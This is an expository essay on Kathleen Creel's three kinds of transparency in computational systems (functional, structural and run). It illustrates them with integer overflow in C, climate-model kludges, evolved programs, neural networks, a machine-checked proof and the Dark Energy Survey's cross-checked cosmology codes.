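# Functional, structural and run transparency: three ways of understanding a computational system

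## Three things one can know about a program

Functional, structural and run transparency are three kinds of knowledge about a computational system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion when the code ran. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished and named the three in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2020). She uses "opacity" to mean a lack of transparency.

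Creel had scientific computing in mind. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. When physicists there considered using neural networks to do the sorting, some colleagues objected because they wanted to be able to check why a collision had been discarded. Paul Humphreys had argued in 2004 that computational science must stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed, and Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had argued in 2010 that for some climate models no method could supply the transparency they described. Creel replied that a scientist who cannot have every kind of transparency may still get the kind that the task requires. Philosophers of science still use her division. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies it to software that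 reconstructs images of black holes, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) lists her paper among the landmarks of the literature on opacity.

### A program that adds

A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n should return 10 when given 4, and 5,050 when given 100. The full list of such pairs, one for every n, is the program's input-output function. It specifies the right answer for each n, but not how to compute it.

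One way to add the whole numbers from 1 to n is a loop that starts with a total of zero and adds each number in turn. Another is the formula n(n+1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving however large n is. The formula works because two copies of the list, one written forwards and one backwards, line up into n pairs that each add up to n+1, and the sum is half the total of those pairs. The loop and the formula are different algorithms for the same input-output function, so nobody could tell from a list of inputs and outputs which of them a program uses.

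An algorithm still has to become code. In the programming language C the loop might look like this:

```
long sum_to(long n) {
    long total = 0;
    for (long i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        total = total + i;
    return total;
}
```

Writing the same loop in C instead of Python, with different instructions, would change the program's text but not its algorithm.

For n = 100,000, the C version should return 5,000,050,000, and on an ordinary 64-bit Linux machine it does. On Windows it returns 705,082,704. The type `long` has 64 bits on the Linux machine but only 32 on Windows, and a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The running total passes that limit at the 65,536th addition. The C standard does not define what happens next. In practice the processor keeps the lowest 32 bits and drops the rest, which turns the total into a large negative number. The total then climbs, passes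 zero again at the 92,682nd addition, and ends as a plausible positive number exactly 2³² below the right answer.

To explain the result 705,082,704, one has to know the input and the machine. The input-output function pairs 100,000 with 5,000,050,000, and the algorithm adds whole numbers that have no upper limit, so neither accounts for the wrong result. The C text does not determine the result either, because the same text gives the right answer on one machine and the wrong one on another.

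The formula also fails in 32 bits, but at a smaller n than the loop. Its intermediate product n(n+1) exceeds the limit at n = 46,341, before it is halved. For every n from there to 65,535, the loop gives the right answer and the formula gives a wrong one on the same machine. Two programs that have the same input-output function in theory can therefore give different outputs when they run, and someone who knows which algorithm is running and how wide the integers are can work out where.

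### Creel's definitions and some rival uses

Creel defines a system as functionally transparent when one can know the high-level, logical rules by which it turns a given input into an output. More briefly, she describes this as knowing *which* algorithm the program instantiates. For `sum_to`, this means knowing that the program uses the loop rather than the formula.

Structural transparency is knowing *how* the program instantiates the algorithm. Here that includes knowing that `total` holds the sum so far, that `i` holds the next number to add, and that `<=` includes n in the sum, whereas `<` would exclude it. Creel adds that one has to understand how the code as written brings about the result, not just be able to read it. For a six-line program, reading the code and understanding it in this way are nearly the same, but for a climate model they differ greatly.

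Run transparency is knowing how one particular run of the program went, including the machine it ran on and the data it received. In the example, a puzzled user learns about the 32-bit total through this kind of knowledge. Creel also holds that a person can have any one of the three kinds of knowledge without the others, a claim that needs a separate argument.

Other papers use the phrase "functional transparency" more loosely, often to mean knowing the input-output function. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) uses it for insight into the connection between a system's input and its output. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) defines it strictly, but differently from Creel. There, a model is functionally transparent when its prediction is, up to a fixed transformation, a sum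 of terms that each depend on one input or a pair of inputs. An actuary can then plot what the driver's age or the car's power contributes to the premium. The adding program meets this definition trivially because it has a single input, so its whole function is one such term, whether a loop or a formula computes it.

*Contextual Trust* (2023), a thesis that applies Creel's categories to AI models, mistakenly says that she means "functional" in the mathematical sense of function. A mathematical function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, which is the same for the loop and the formula. The thesis's own examples, such as a sketch of the algorithm in pseudocode, are closer to her meaning. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) restates Creel's three forms and then warns that its own "structural" is often closer to her "functional". From here on, the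 terms have Creel's senses, and functional transparency always means knowing the algorithm.

### Opaque to whom

Whether a program is opaque depends on who is looking at it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008, in print 2009) gives the standard definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t at least one of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

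Both definitions mention an agent, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes that no computing system is opaque in itself, only to somebody. The Windows run above is opaque to a user who sees 705,082,704 on the screen but transparent to a colleague who knows about the 32 bits. Once the colleague explains, it is no longer opaque to the user. Essential opacity is also relative, but to a kind of agent rather than to what one individual happens to know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that Humphreys allowed for science that other computers can follow and humans cannot. The impossibility is also practical. Zednik reads it as depending on the agent's time, money and computing power, and Greif as holding only insofar as the agent cannot realistically overcome those limits. This makes "essential" a weaker term than it sounds, and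 whether it applies to any opacity of neural networks has to wait until the kinds are clear.

Humphreys deliberately leaves open what counts as an epistemically relevant element. He says it varies with the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a proof that one reader needs and another skips as trivial. A person who does one addition every five seconds could check the whole run for n = 100,000 in about 140 hours, but would need nearly 160 years for n = one billion. If every intermediate total is a relevant element, the longer run is essentially opaque to any single human being. If the relevant element is the rule "add the next number", a schoolchild knows everything relevant. Which answer is right depends on the purpose, since someone looking for an overflow needs the totals and someone learning the method does not. Creel's division can be read as a way of sorting the elements,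 so that "opaque" no longer has to cover ignorance of the rule, the code and the totals together.

David Marr, who studied vision, made a similar division. He held that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels. The first, *computational theory*, covers what the device computes and why. The second, *representation and algorithm*, covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The third, *hardware implementation*, covers how a physical thing carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition because addition matches our sense of what a basket of shopping should cost. Its algorithm may be the one taught in school, adding digits from the right and carrying, and either cogs or transistors can perform these steps.

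In a footnote, Creel writes that her three forms of transparency and Marr's levels grew out of the same ideas about classical computation. She says only that functional transparency is "similar" to his level of representation and algorithm, and run transparency to his level of hardware implementation. She names no counterpart for structural transparency, and none of her three forms matches Marr's computational theory, which covers the input-output function and its purpose. *Contextual Trust* therefore overstates the fit when it describes her three forms as mirroring his three levels. Even the two matches are rough. Marr puts the choice of number format alongside the algorithm, while the 32-bit total appeared above only as a fact about a run. His hardware level also describes a type of machine, whereas a run is a single event with its own data.

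Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) labels intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. A company that sells `sum_to` and withholds the source code is concealing it. A customer who has the source but cannot read C lacks the training. Cognitive mismatch remains even when nobody hides anything and everybody is competent. Burrell traced it to the gap between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and reasoning on a human scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that she separated the three forms because they call for different remedies. A disclosure law can end secrecy and a programming course can end illiteracy, but neither does much about the mismatch. Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who have full access, and the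 same restriction applies from here on.

### What a neural network is

The hardest cases for these categories are neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. A network consists of simple units that each take in several numbers, multiply each one by a number called its *weight*, add the products and apply a fixed rule to the sum. In the perceptron, an early version that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, the unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with two binary inputs, both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the same unit compute OR, with no change to the code.

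A deep network arranges such units in many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with smoother rules. The units' outputs are called *activations*. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights every time. Large networks have billions of weights.

The weights usually start out random, and a procedure called *training* adjusts them. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, calculates for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would shrink the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. According to Zednik, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the material to learn from, but typically not the final values of the weights. Using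 the trained network, with its weights fixed, is called *inference*.

A trained network therefore involves two algorithms. People wrote the learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the finished weights carry out. Suppose someone trains a network on pairs from the adding program (3 with 6, 4 with 10, 5 with 15 and so on) until it gets them all right. No one has put a loop or a formula into it. The pairs are entries in the input-output function, so they fit the loop, the formula and any other method that gives the same answers equally well.

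A language model is a network that works on text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It takes in the text so far and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A short piece of ordinary code picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes through the same weights, and each pass produces its own activations. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same model can give different replies to the same question.

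## Functional transparency: knowing which algorithm a system carries out

Someone who has functional transparency of a program can describe its steps without mentioning the programming language or variable names. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, that different programs for the same job often share an algorithm and differ only in how they represent its values. A route planner might store its map as a table of distances or as a list of the roads leaving each town. If it always extends the shortest route found so far, the algorithm is the same either way.

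The quickest way to learn which algorithm ordinary software uses is to read the specification or ask the programmers, who usually set out to implement a particular method. But many specifications define only what output each input should produce. For example, dozens of sorting methods would satisfy "Return the names in alphabetical order". Even when a specification names a method, the finished program may not implement it.

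Reading the code shows what the programmers actually wrote. Experienced readers rely largely on recognising patterns. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) spends more than a page proving that a two-line loop finds the first value in a sequence that meets a condition, then admits that any competent programmer finds this obvious. He suggests that such a programmer is unconsciously relying on a theorem that he or she once proved but no longer remembers proving. Pattern recognition works on familiar code, though no mechanical procedure can work out what every possible program computes (Rice's theorem). Where the code is secret or too tangled to read, people test the system instead.

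### Why testing falls short

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Trying every input is still impractical on faster machines. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years.

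Testers therefore have to sample, and a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception, which Dijkstra allowed in principle, that a function can be tested completely if it has few enough possible inputs. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 cases, which a laptop can test in an instant.

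Even testing a program on every possible input establishes only its input-output function. For example, one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another uses a version of the formula n(n+1)/2 that halves whichever of n and n+1 is even before multiplying. On a machine with 32-bit integers, the two programs agree for every positive n below the largest the type can hold. They even return the same wrong answer, 705,082,704, for n = 100,000. Someone with a full table of these outputs could not tell which program produced it. Running time might help distinguish them, because the loop takes longer as n grows, but the table does not include running times.

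Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the program as a black box. Someone who has read the loop can argue that if the total is right after one step, it is right after the next, as long as it still fits in the integer type. This argument covers billions of untested cases. But making it requires already knowing the algorithm, so it can't replace finding out what the algorithm is.

### Kludges in climate models

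A specification can be accurate at first and become false as the program grows. Philosophers' standard example is the global climate model, a program that simulates the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans. At its core, the program solves equations from established physics on a grid. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers represent their overall effect with sub-models called *parameterisations*. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, gives the example of moisture. Modellers choose a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up, rather than following water vapour molecule by molecule, and adjust it until the whole model matches known observations. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, and most of them have no clear physical meaning.

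Modellers also add *kludges*, local fixes that make the software work but have no theoretical motive. Lenhard found some in an engineering laboratory that was simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure used in chemical processing. The engineers had built their simulation partly from proprietary modules whose code they could not see, though everyone in the field knew it was poor. So they altered their own code around the modules until the simulation behaved as expected in known cases.

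Suppose a climate model's documentation gives a rule for computing cloud cover from humidity and temperature. The ocean module runs slightly warm, which produces too much cloud over the tropics, so a programmer with a deadline multiplies tropical cloud cover by 0.9. The output now matches the satellite data, but the model no longer follows the documented rule, and the 0.9 doesn't represent any property of clouds. If a colleague later corrects the ocean module, the cloud cover will be wrong again, and the easiest fix will be another kludge. After twenty years of such fixes, the documentation may describe an algorithm that the model no longer carries out.

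Lenhard and Winsberg built a pessimistic argument on such cases in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010). It starts from what they call fuzzy modularity, meaning that the modules of a climate model interact continually while it runs, so the output cannot be divided into separate contributions. Modellers also design each new module to suit the ones already in place. Kludges tie the modules together further, because each kludge makes sense only within the model as it stood when modellers added it. Later components depend on earlier ones, including kludges, which makes the old parts hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

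They conclude that modellers lack "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole, so a comparison with observations tests the entire model at once. As evidence, they cite projects in which modelling groups ran their models under common conditions, hoping to trace errors to particular components, but largely had to postpone that goal. They call climate models "analytically impenetrable" in a passage quoted by Newman (2015) in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, and they do not expect the situation to improve.

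Creel accepts much of this. In her terms, kludges impede functional transparency because they may change the algorithm that a model appears to have, and she agrees that scientists cannot always remove the resulting opacity. But Lenhard and Winsberg want transparency in order to detect artefacts, and she replies that knowing the algorithm is not always the way to find them, since some artefacts come from the hardware or the data and leave the algorithm unchanged. Kludging is also only one of several sources of opacity. This is a good argument against giving up on transparency altogether, but it gives no reason to be less pessimistic about knowing the algorithm.

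Other critics attack the pessimism directly. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that the evidence comes from comparing many models at once. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups took part, and their models differed in many unsystematic ways. Failure to explain why 31 models disagree does not show that nobody can understand one of them. He also describes a successful diagnosis by scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose model produced surface temperatures that were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in varying configurations and traced the change mainly to the components that produce clouds.

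Newman denies that kludges are intrinsic to complex models. He regards them as "technical debt", the extra work that results later from cutting corners early in a project, and thinks good software engineering can limit it. Lenhard concedes that the decay is not inevitable, although he thinks deadlines and borrowed software constantly push programmers towards it.

These replies make "impossible" hard to defend. They do less to restore functional transparency, because one can find the component responsible for an error without knowing the whole algorithm. After 300 runs, the scientists knew where the excess warmth came from, but they would still have needed much more work to write down all the rules the model follows, including every kludge.

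### Programs that evolve

People write every line of a climate model, including the kludges, but in *genetic programming* a computer produces the program by a process loosely modelled on natural selection. *A genetic programming tutorial* lists the choices the user makes beforehand, which include the *terminals* (inputs and constants) that the programs may use, the basic functions that combine them and a measure of fitness for scoring the programs.

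Suppose a user wants a program for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The terminals are n, 1 and 2, and the functions are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The fitness measure is the total error on three examples, in which inputs of 3, 4 and 5 should give 6, 10 and 15. A run could go as follows.

1. The computer generates a population of random expressions, among them (n × n)/2 and n + (n + 1).
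2. It runs each expression on the three inputs and adds up the errors. The expression (n × n)/2 gives 4.5, 8 and 12.5, and n + (n + 1) gives 7, 9 and 11. Both have a total error of 6, which is good for a random start.
3. It selects parents, favouring those with small errors, and swaps randomly chosen parts between them. If one n in (n × n)/2 changes places with the (n + 1) in the other parent, one of the offspring is (n × (n + 1))/2, which has no error at all.
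4. It also makes random changes to some programs, for instance turning a 2 into a 1. These are the mutations.
5. It repeats the scoring, selection and variation on each new generation until a program is good enough or the time runs out, and returns the best one found.

Anyone can recognise the winning program in such a small contest, but programs evolved for real tasks are often long and unintuitive. Creel uses them as her example of a system whose class of algorithm people know without knowing the algorithm itself. In this small contest, the class is every expression built from n, 1, 2 and the four operations, which the user knew before the run began.

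Much of an evolved program's length is idle code, which has no effect on the result. For example, a run might return (n × (n + 1))/2 + (n − n) × (n × n + 2), where the second term is always zero. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) recounts that early researchers were baffled to find that the overwhelming majority of the code was idle in long enough runs. Researchers call this growth *bloat*. One explanation is that idle code protects a program's offspring, because most swaps damage a working program but a swap that lands in idle code changes nothing. Users can penalise long programs, but *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that strong limits on size may discard useful building blocks too early.

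Banzhaf and Bakurov remove the padding afterwards. Their method runs every part of an evolved program on the training data. Where a large part and a small part give the same outputs, it replaces the large one with the small one. On five benchmark datasets, they found much smaller programs within the evolved ones. They present genetic programming as more transparent than deep neural networks, whereas Creel chose it to illustrate opacity. The two views are compatible because each operation in an evolved program is legible, and the main obstacle to understanding the whole is its size, which a patient reader with the right tools can partly reduce.

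The simplified program may still mislead. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) explains that the computer scores programs on samples because running them on every possible input is impractical or impossible. Selection, like testing, can therefore miss errors on inputs outside the sample. The expression (n × (n + 1))/2 + (n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) has a perfect score on the three examples because the added term is zero at 3, 4 and 5, but for n = 6 it returns 27 instead of 21. The simplification method compares outputs on the same training examples, so it would remove the added term and show the user the correct formula, even though the evolved program computes something else.

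### What knowledge of the algorithm gives, and what it misses

Someone who knows the full expression can predict the flawed program's output on untried inputs. It overshoots by (n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5), which is 884,640 at n = 100, where the right answer is 5,050. The three tests it passed did not reveal this error. Knowing the algorithm also explains existing results, because it shows which features of the input mattered and how the program combined them. Creel allows for partial versions of this knowledge, such as the short list of influential factors that the tool LIME produces for a single decision.

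Explaining a program's output may not explain the phenomenon the program models. Creel discusses a 1978 model by the economist Ray Fair, in which a strong economy outweighs other factors and returns the party in power to office. She uses it to show that tracing a forecast to one component, here the economy, does not bring understanding, since later writers still wanted to know what lay behind the correlation. But the model's rule is easy to state. Those writers didn't know how prosperity turns into votes, and transparency about the program would not have told them.

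Knowing the algorithm is also not enough to locate anything in the code. A modeller may know that the climate model reduces tropical cloud cover by a tenth and want to remove the reduction, but she still has to find the lines that apply it and work out which other parts of the program depend on them.

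## Structural transparency: knowing how the code carries out the algorithm

A text search might find the line that multiplies tropical cloud cover by 0.9 within a minute, but it would not show what else depends on that line. That takes structural transparency, an understanding of how the lines work together. Someone can read a whole program, understand every line and still lack it, even when the program is as short as this one:

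```
void swap(long *a, long *b) {
    *a = *a + *b;
    *b = *a - *b;
    *a = *a - *b;
}

void sort(long list[], long n) {
    for (long i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
        long m = i;
        for (long j = i + 1; j < n; j++)
            if (list[j] < list[m]) m = j;
        if (m != i) swap(&list[i], &list[m]);
    }
}
```

The `sort` part works through a list from the front. At each position it finds the smallest number from there onwards and swaps it with the number at that position. This is selection sort, a textbook algorithm, and a reader who recognises it has functional transparency. The `swap` part makes the exchange without spare storage. Given 3 and 10, it replaces the 3 with their sum, 13, then replaces the 10 with 13 − 10 = 3, and then replaces the 13 with 13 − 3 = 10.

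The condition `if (m != i)` skips the exchange when the smallest number is already in place, because `swap` would destroy a number by exchanging it with itself. When `a` and `b` refer to the same place in memory, the first line of `swap` doubles the number there and the second subtracts the result from itself, which leaves 0. A programmer tidying the code might delete the condition, thinking that it only saves time and that exchanging a number with itself does no harm. The program would then turn 2, 9, 5 into 0, 5, 9. The programmer would have understood each line without knowing that `swap` needs two different places, or that the condition in `sort` guarantees them.

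### Steps that a person could follow

Under the definition of transparency in Humphreys's 2004 book, which Greif quotes, one must be able to divide what happens between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable" both alone and in combination with the others. For a climate model, this could mean defending the methods used for clouds and for the ocean, and the way the two parts exchange results.

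Humphreys also attributed opacity partly to speed. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Extending Ourselves* lists two sources of opacity from the book: a computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs. Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent.

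A similar idea in machine learning includes a time limit. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction within a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a model's type alone does not make it transparent, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an enormous list of rules.

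Lipton notices that the standard can apply to the size of the whole model or to the length of the computation behind one prediction. A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. A full tree of yes-or-no questions, 20 levels deep, contains over a million questions, but any one case meets only 20 of them. At five seconds a question, a person could make a prediction in under two minutes but would need about 1,450 hours to read the tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which caps both the length of a prediction and the size of the tree.

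Lipton's second notion, *decomposability*, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a question in a medical decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which anyone can understand on its own. But Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. The meaning of one part can depend on which other parts are present. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. If older people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu, vaccination can look harmful in a model that leaves out age.

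### Length, paths and combination

Creel objects that the obstacle is the number of steps, not their speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a person can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. She imagines printing out the thousands of cases in a computer-aided proof and checking them line by line, and notes that for some programs this would take longer than a human life. If such a program counts as transparent in principle, so does every program, because its path of execution can always be traced. Creel acknowledges that Lipton's time limit avoids this problem.

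Her next objection, which the time limit does not address, is that tracing one path reveals little about the whole program. Suppose a certain input makes a program stop at once with an error message. That path is easy to follow, but nobody would call the program transparent because of it. The sorting program without its condition is a less obvious case. A person who traces it on 9, 2, 5 sees every step go as intended and ends with 2, 5, 9. But the program sorts only two of the six possible orders of these numbers correctly and corrupts the other four.

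Creel considers requiring a person to follow every path through the program, which she thinks Lipton may have meant. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has about a trillion paths, and following them at one a minute would take about two million years. She also points out that a person can't know they have covered every path unless they already know how the program fits together, which is the structural knowledge that tracing was supposed to provide.

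Her remaining objection would hold even for a reader with unlimited time, who could check every step and still not see how the steps interact to carry out the algorithm or how much each contributes to the result. According to Greif, this is because the same elementary operations can serve in countless different computations, and different sets of operations can do the same job, so the properties of the elements do not determine the properties of the whole. The one addition and two subtractions that exchange two numbers in `swap` could also update a bank balance. Beisbart (2021) likewise argues that having too many computations to check by hand is only one way in which simulations are opaque.

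This is slightly unfair to Humphreys, because his definition requires the steps to be acceptable in combination. The objection counts more against his remark about slowing the computation down than against the definition. But steps can be acceptable in combination and still leave a reader without understanding, as a recent mathematical proof illustrates.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and the wider Lean community, certified the proof as correct after several independent checkers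 had accepted it. Each step is therefore valid on its own, and together the steps prove the theorem. The statement also looks forward to later work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

The original Lean proof is hard to understand partly because of its length. At five seconds a line, it would take a full-time reader nearly twelve years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that by 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. Reading that version at the same pace would take 13 working days, but a reader could confirm each step and still be unable to say why the argument works. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove, although the Lean proof has no gaps.

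### What a map of the code has to contain

Creel's alternative to tracing is to know how the subcomponents relate to one another. Programmers often record these relations in a code map. The map may be a few boxes joined by lines, or a set of diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for the structure, behaviour and interactions of a program's parts. Someone with an accurate map can often predict how the program will handle an untried input, and knows where to look when the output is wrong.

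The map needs to show what the parts require of each other, as well as which part calls which. In the sorting program, `swap` needs two different places, and the condition in `sort` ensures it gets them. A map with only an arrow from `sort` to `swap` would not have kept the programmer from deleting that condition.

Even a complete map does not make everything predictable. Creel notes that the output of some computations can be learned only by running them, and that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In practice, programmers may be unable to map a climate model accurately because it has so many interacting parts. Creel considers this an accident of size and gradual growth, since a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to map. A neural network is different, in Creel's view, because its parts are so simple and numerous that a map of them would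 not be enough.

### Layers of language and library

A map of one's own code also doesn't cover the code other people wrote. A scientist may write a single line of Python to compute an integral, the area under a curve. That line calls a function from SciPy, a library of scientific routines, which may in turn call code in another language, and all of it eventually becomes machine instructions. Creel stresses that designers hide the lower layers on purpose. If they didn't, every scientist would have to write machine code.

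When a layer is hidden, a programmer can be wrong about it without noticing. In Creel's example, Python's integration functions accept many types of data and may return a number even when they have not performed the calculation the programmer expected, which she calls a silent error.

SciPy's function `trapezoid` estimates the area under a curve from a list of its heights by adding up strips. For the line y = x, the heights at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 should give an area of 0.5. If the programmer supplies only the heights, the function uses a default spacing of one unit and returns 5. The documentation explains this default, but a reader who doesn't know it could not spot the mistake in the programmer's line, and the program does not crash or issue a warning.

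### Two programs for the Dark Energy Survey

Creel's main example of silent errors in scientific software comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study how the universe expands and how matter clumps together. The survey measures how strongly galaxies cluster and how the gravity of matter in front of them distorts their images. To interpret the measurements, the team needs software that predicts what the survey should find under a given set of assumptions, such as the total density of matter, but there are no known correct answers to check those predictions against.

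Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, therefore implemented the same model twice, once in the framework CosmoSIS and once in CosmoLike. CosmoSIS calls the cosmology package CAMB, while CosmoLike calls a different package, CLASS. Both packages calculate the matter power spectrum, a measure of how strongly matter clumps at each scale, and the frameworks convert it into predictions for the survey. CosmoSIS also calls a third package, NICAEA, for part of this conversion, so a scientist using CosmoSIS relied on at least two packages besides the framework.

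The team compared the final predictions and also the intermediate results, including distances, growth factors and power spectra. They then varied each of the model's 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed, to see whether both versions responded alike. The first few rounds uncovered what Krause and colleagues call "actual coding errors". To bring the versions into closer agreement, the team then had to check three kinds of numerical detail:

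- **Integration accuracy.** A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points, and too few points can give the wrong area.
- **Look-up tables.** Programs store quantities that are slow to calculate and estimate the values in between. A table of squares with entries for 2 and 3 would give 6.5 for the square of 2.5, when the right answer is 6.25.
- **Hankel transforms.** These integrals convert a power spectrum into correlations between points on the sky. They involve a wave-like function whose positive and negative stretches partly cancel, so a small error in either can matter a great deal to what remains.

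A careful reader might have caught the coding errors. The numerical problems are much harder to find by reading, because the equation and the line that requests the integral can both be right while the answer is slightly off. The number of points used to compute the integral may be set inside a library that somebody else wrote, and whether it is enough depends on the shape of the function, which other parts of the program determine. A slightly wrong correlation also looks as plausible as a correct one. The second version gave the team an independent value to compare at each stage. If the two versions agreed on distances but not on power spectra, for example, the team could start by checking the steps in between.

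By the end, the versions differed by 0.045 in χ², the sum of squared differences relative to the survey's statistical errors. If the data points were uncorrelated, shifting one of them by about a fifth of its error bar would make the same difference. Krause and colleagues concluded that they could use the two versions interchangeably.

Creel describes the episode as a comparison of CLASS and CAMB that revealed integration errors cosmologists had not known about. But the team compared two larger programs built on those packages, and the passage she quotes does not attribute the errors to either package. It also lists integration accuracy among the details that needed checking later, separately from the coding errors. The case supports her point that mistakes can go unnoticed in scientific software, but it does not show that CLASS or CAMB was faulty.

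Comparing two programs also cannot expose a mistake they share. CAMB and CLASS use the same published calibration of HALOFIT, a formula that predicts how matter clumps where gravity has made the pattern too complicated for simpler equations. An error in that calibration would have shifted both predictions in the same way, so they would still have agreed. The team reduced its exposure to such errors by excluding measurements at the smallest scales, where its model was least reliable.

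## Run transparency: knowing what happened in one execution

A cosmologist who knows the algorithm behind both Dark Energy Survey programs and understands every line of their code may still need run transparency to explain an odd result from one run. The cause might be a damaged data file, a library that someone updated the night before, or a faulty chip.

According to Creel, this kind of knowledge exposes artefacts that arise where a program meets the hardware, where it meets data its programmers did not expect, and where a compiler translates it into machine code. A full record of a run would contain:

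- the input, including settings the user left at their defaults, such as the one-unit spacing in `trapezoid`;
- the version of the program and of every library it called;
- the machine code the compiler produced, which fixes details such as the width of `long`;
- the hardware and its condition at the time, including any fault in its circuits;
- the random seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its random-looking choices, because the same seed always yields the same sequence;
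- the order of operations, wherever several processors share the work.

If the same starting conditions always lead to the same result, someone with these six items can run the program again and inspect any step, so the record doesn't need to include every intermediate number. A log of every total in the Windows run of `sum_to` would have 100,000 entries, but a replay needs only the input, the compiled program and a similar machine. Replay fails when the record lacks something that affected the run, or when the error does not happen again.

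### Bit flips and arrest records

Creel illustrates run opacity with one problem in hardware and one in data. The hardware problem affects telescopes that hang from balloons and measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, flip bits in the telescopes' electronics. If a stored value is 5,050 and a particle flips the bit worth 4,096, the value becomes 954. The code contains no mistake, and rerunning it on the ground would give the right answer.

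Teams therefore fly special circuits that are less susceptible to flips and can detect and repair those that occur. A simple way to detect a flip is to store an extra bit with each number to show whether its count of 1s is odd or even. In binary, 5,050 has eight 1s and 954 has seven, so after the flip the extra bit no longer matches. With several extra bits, a circuit can also locate the flipped bit and flip it back.

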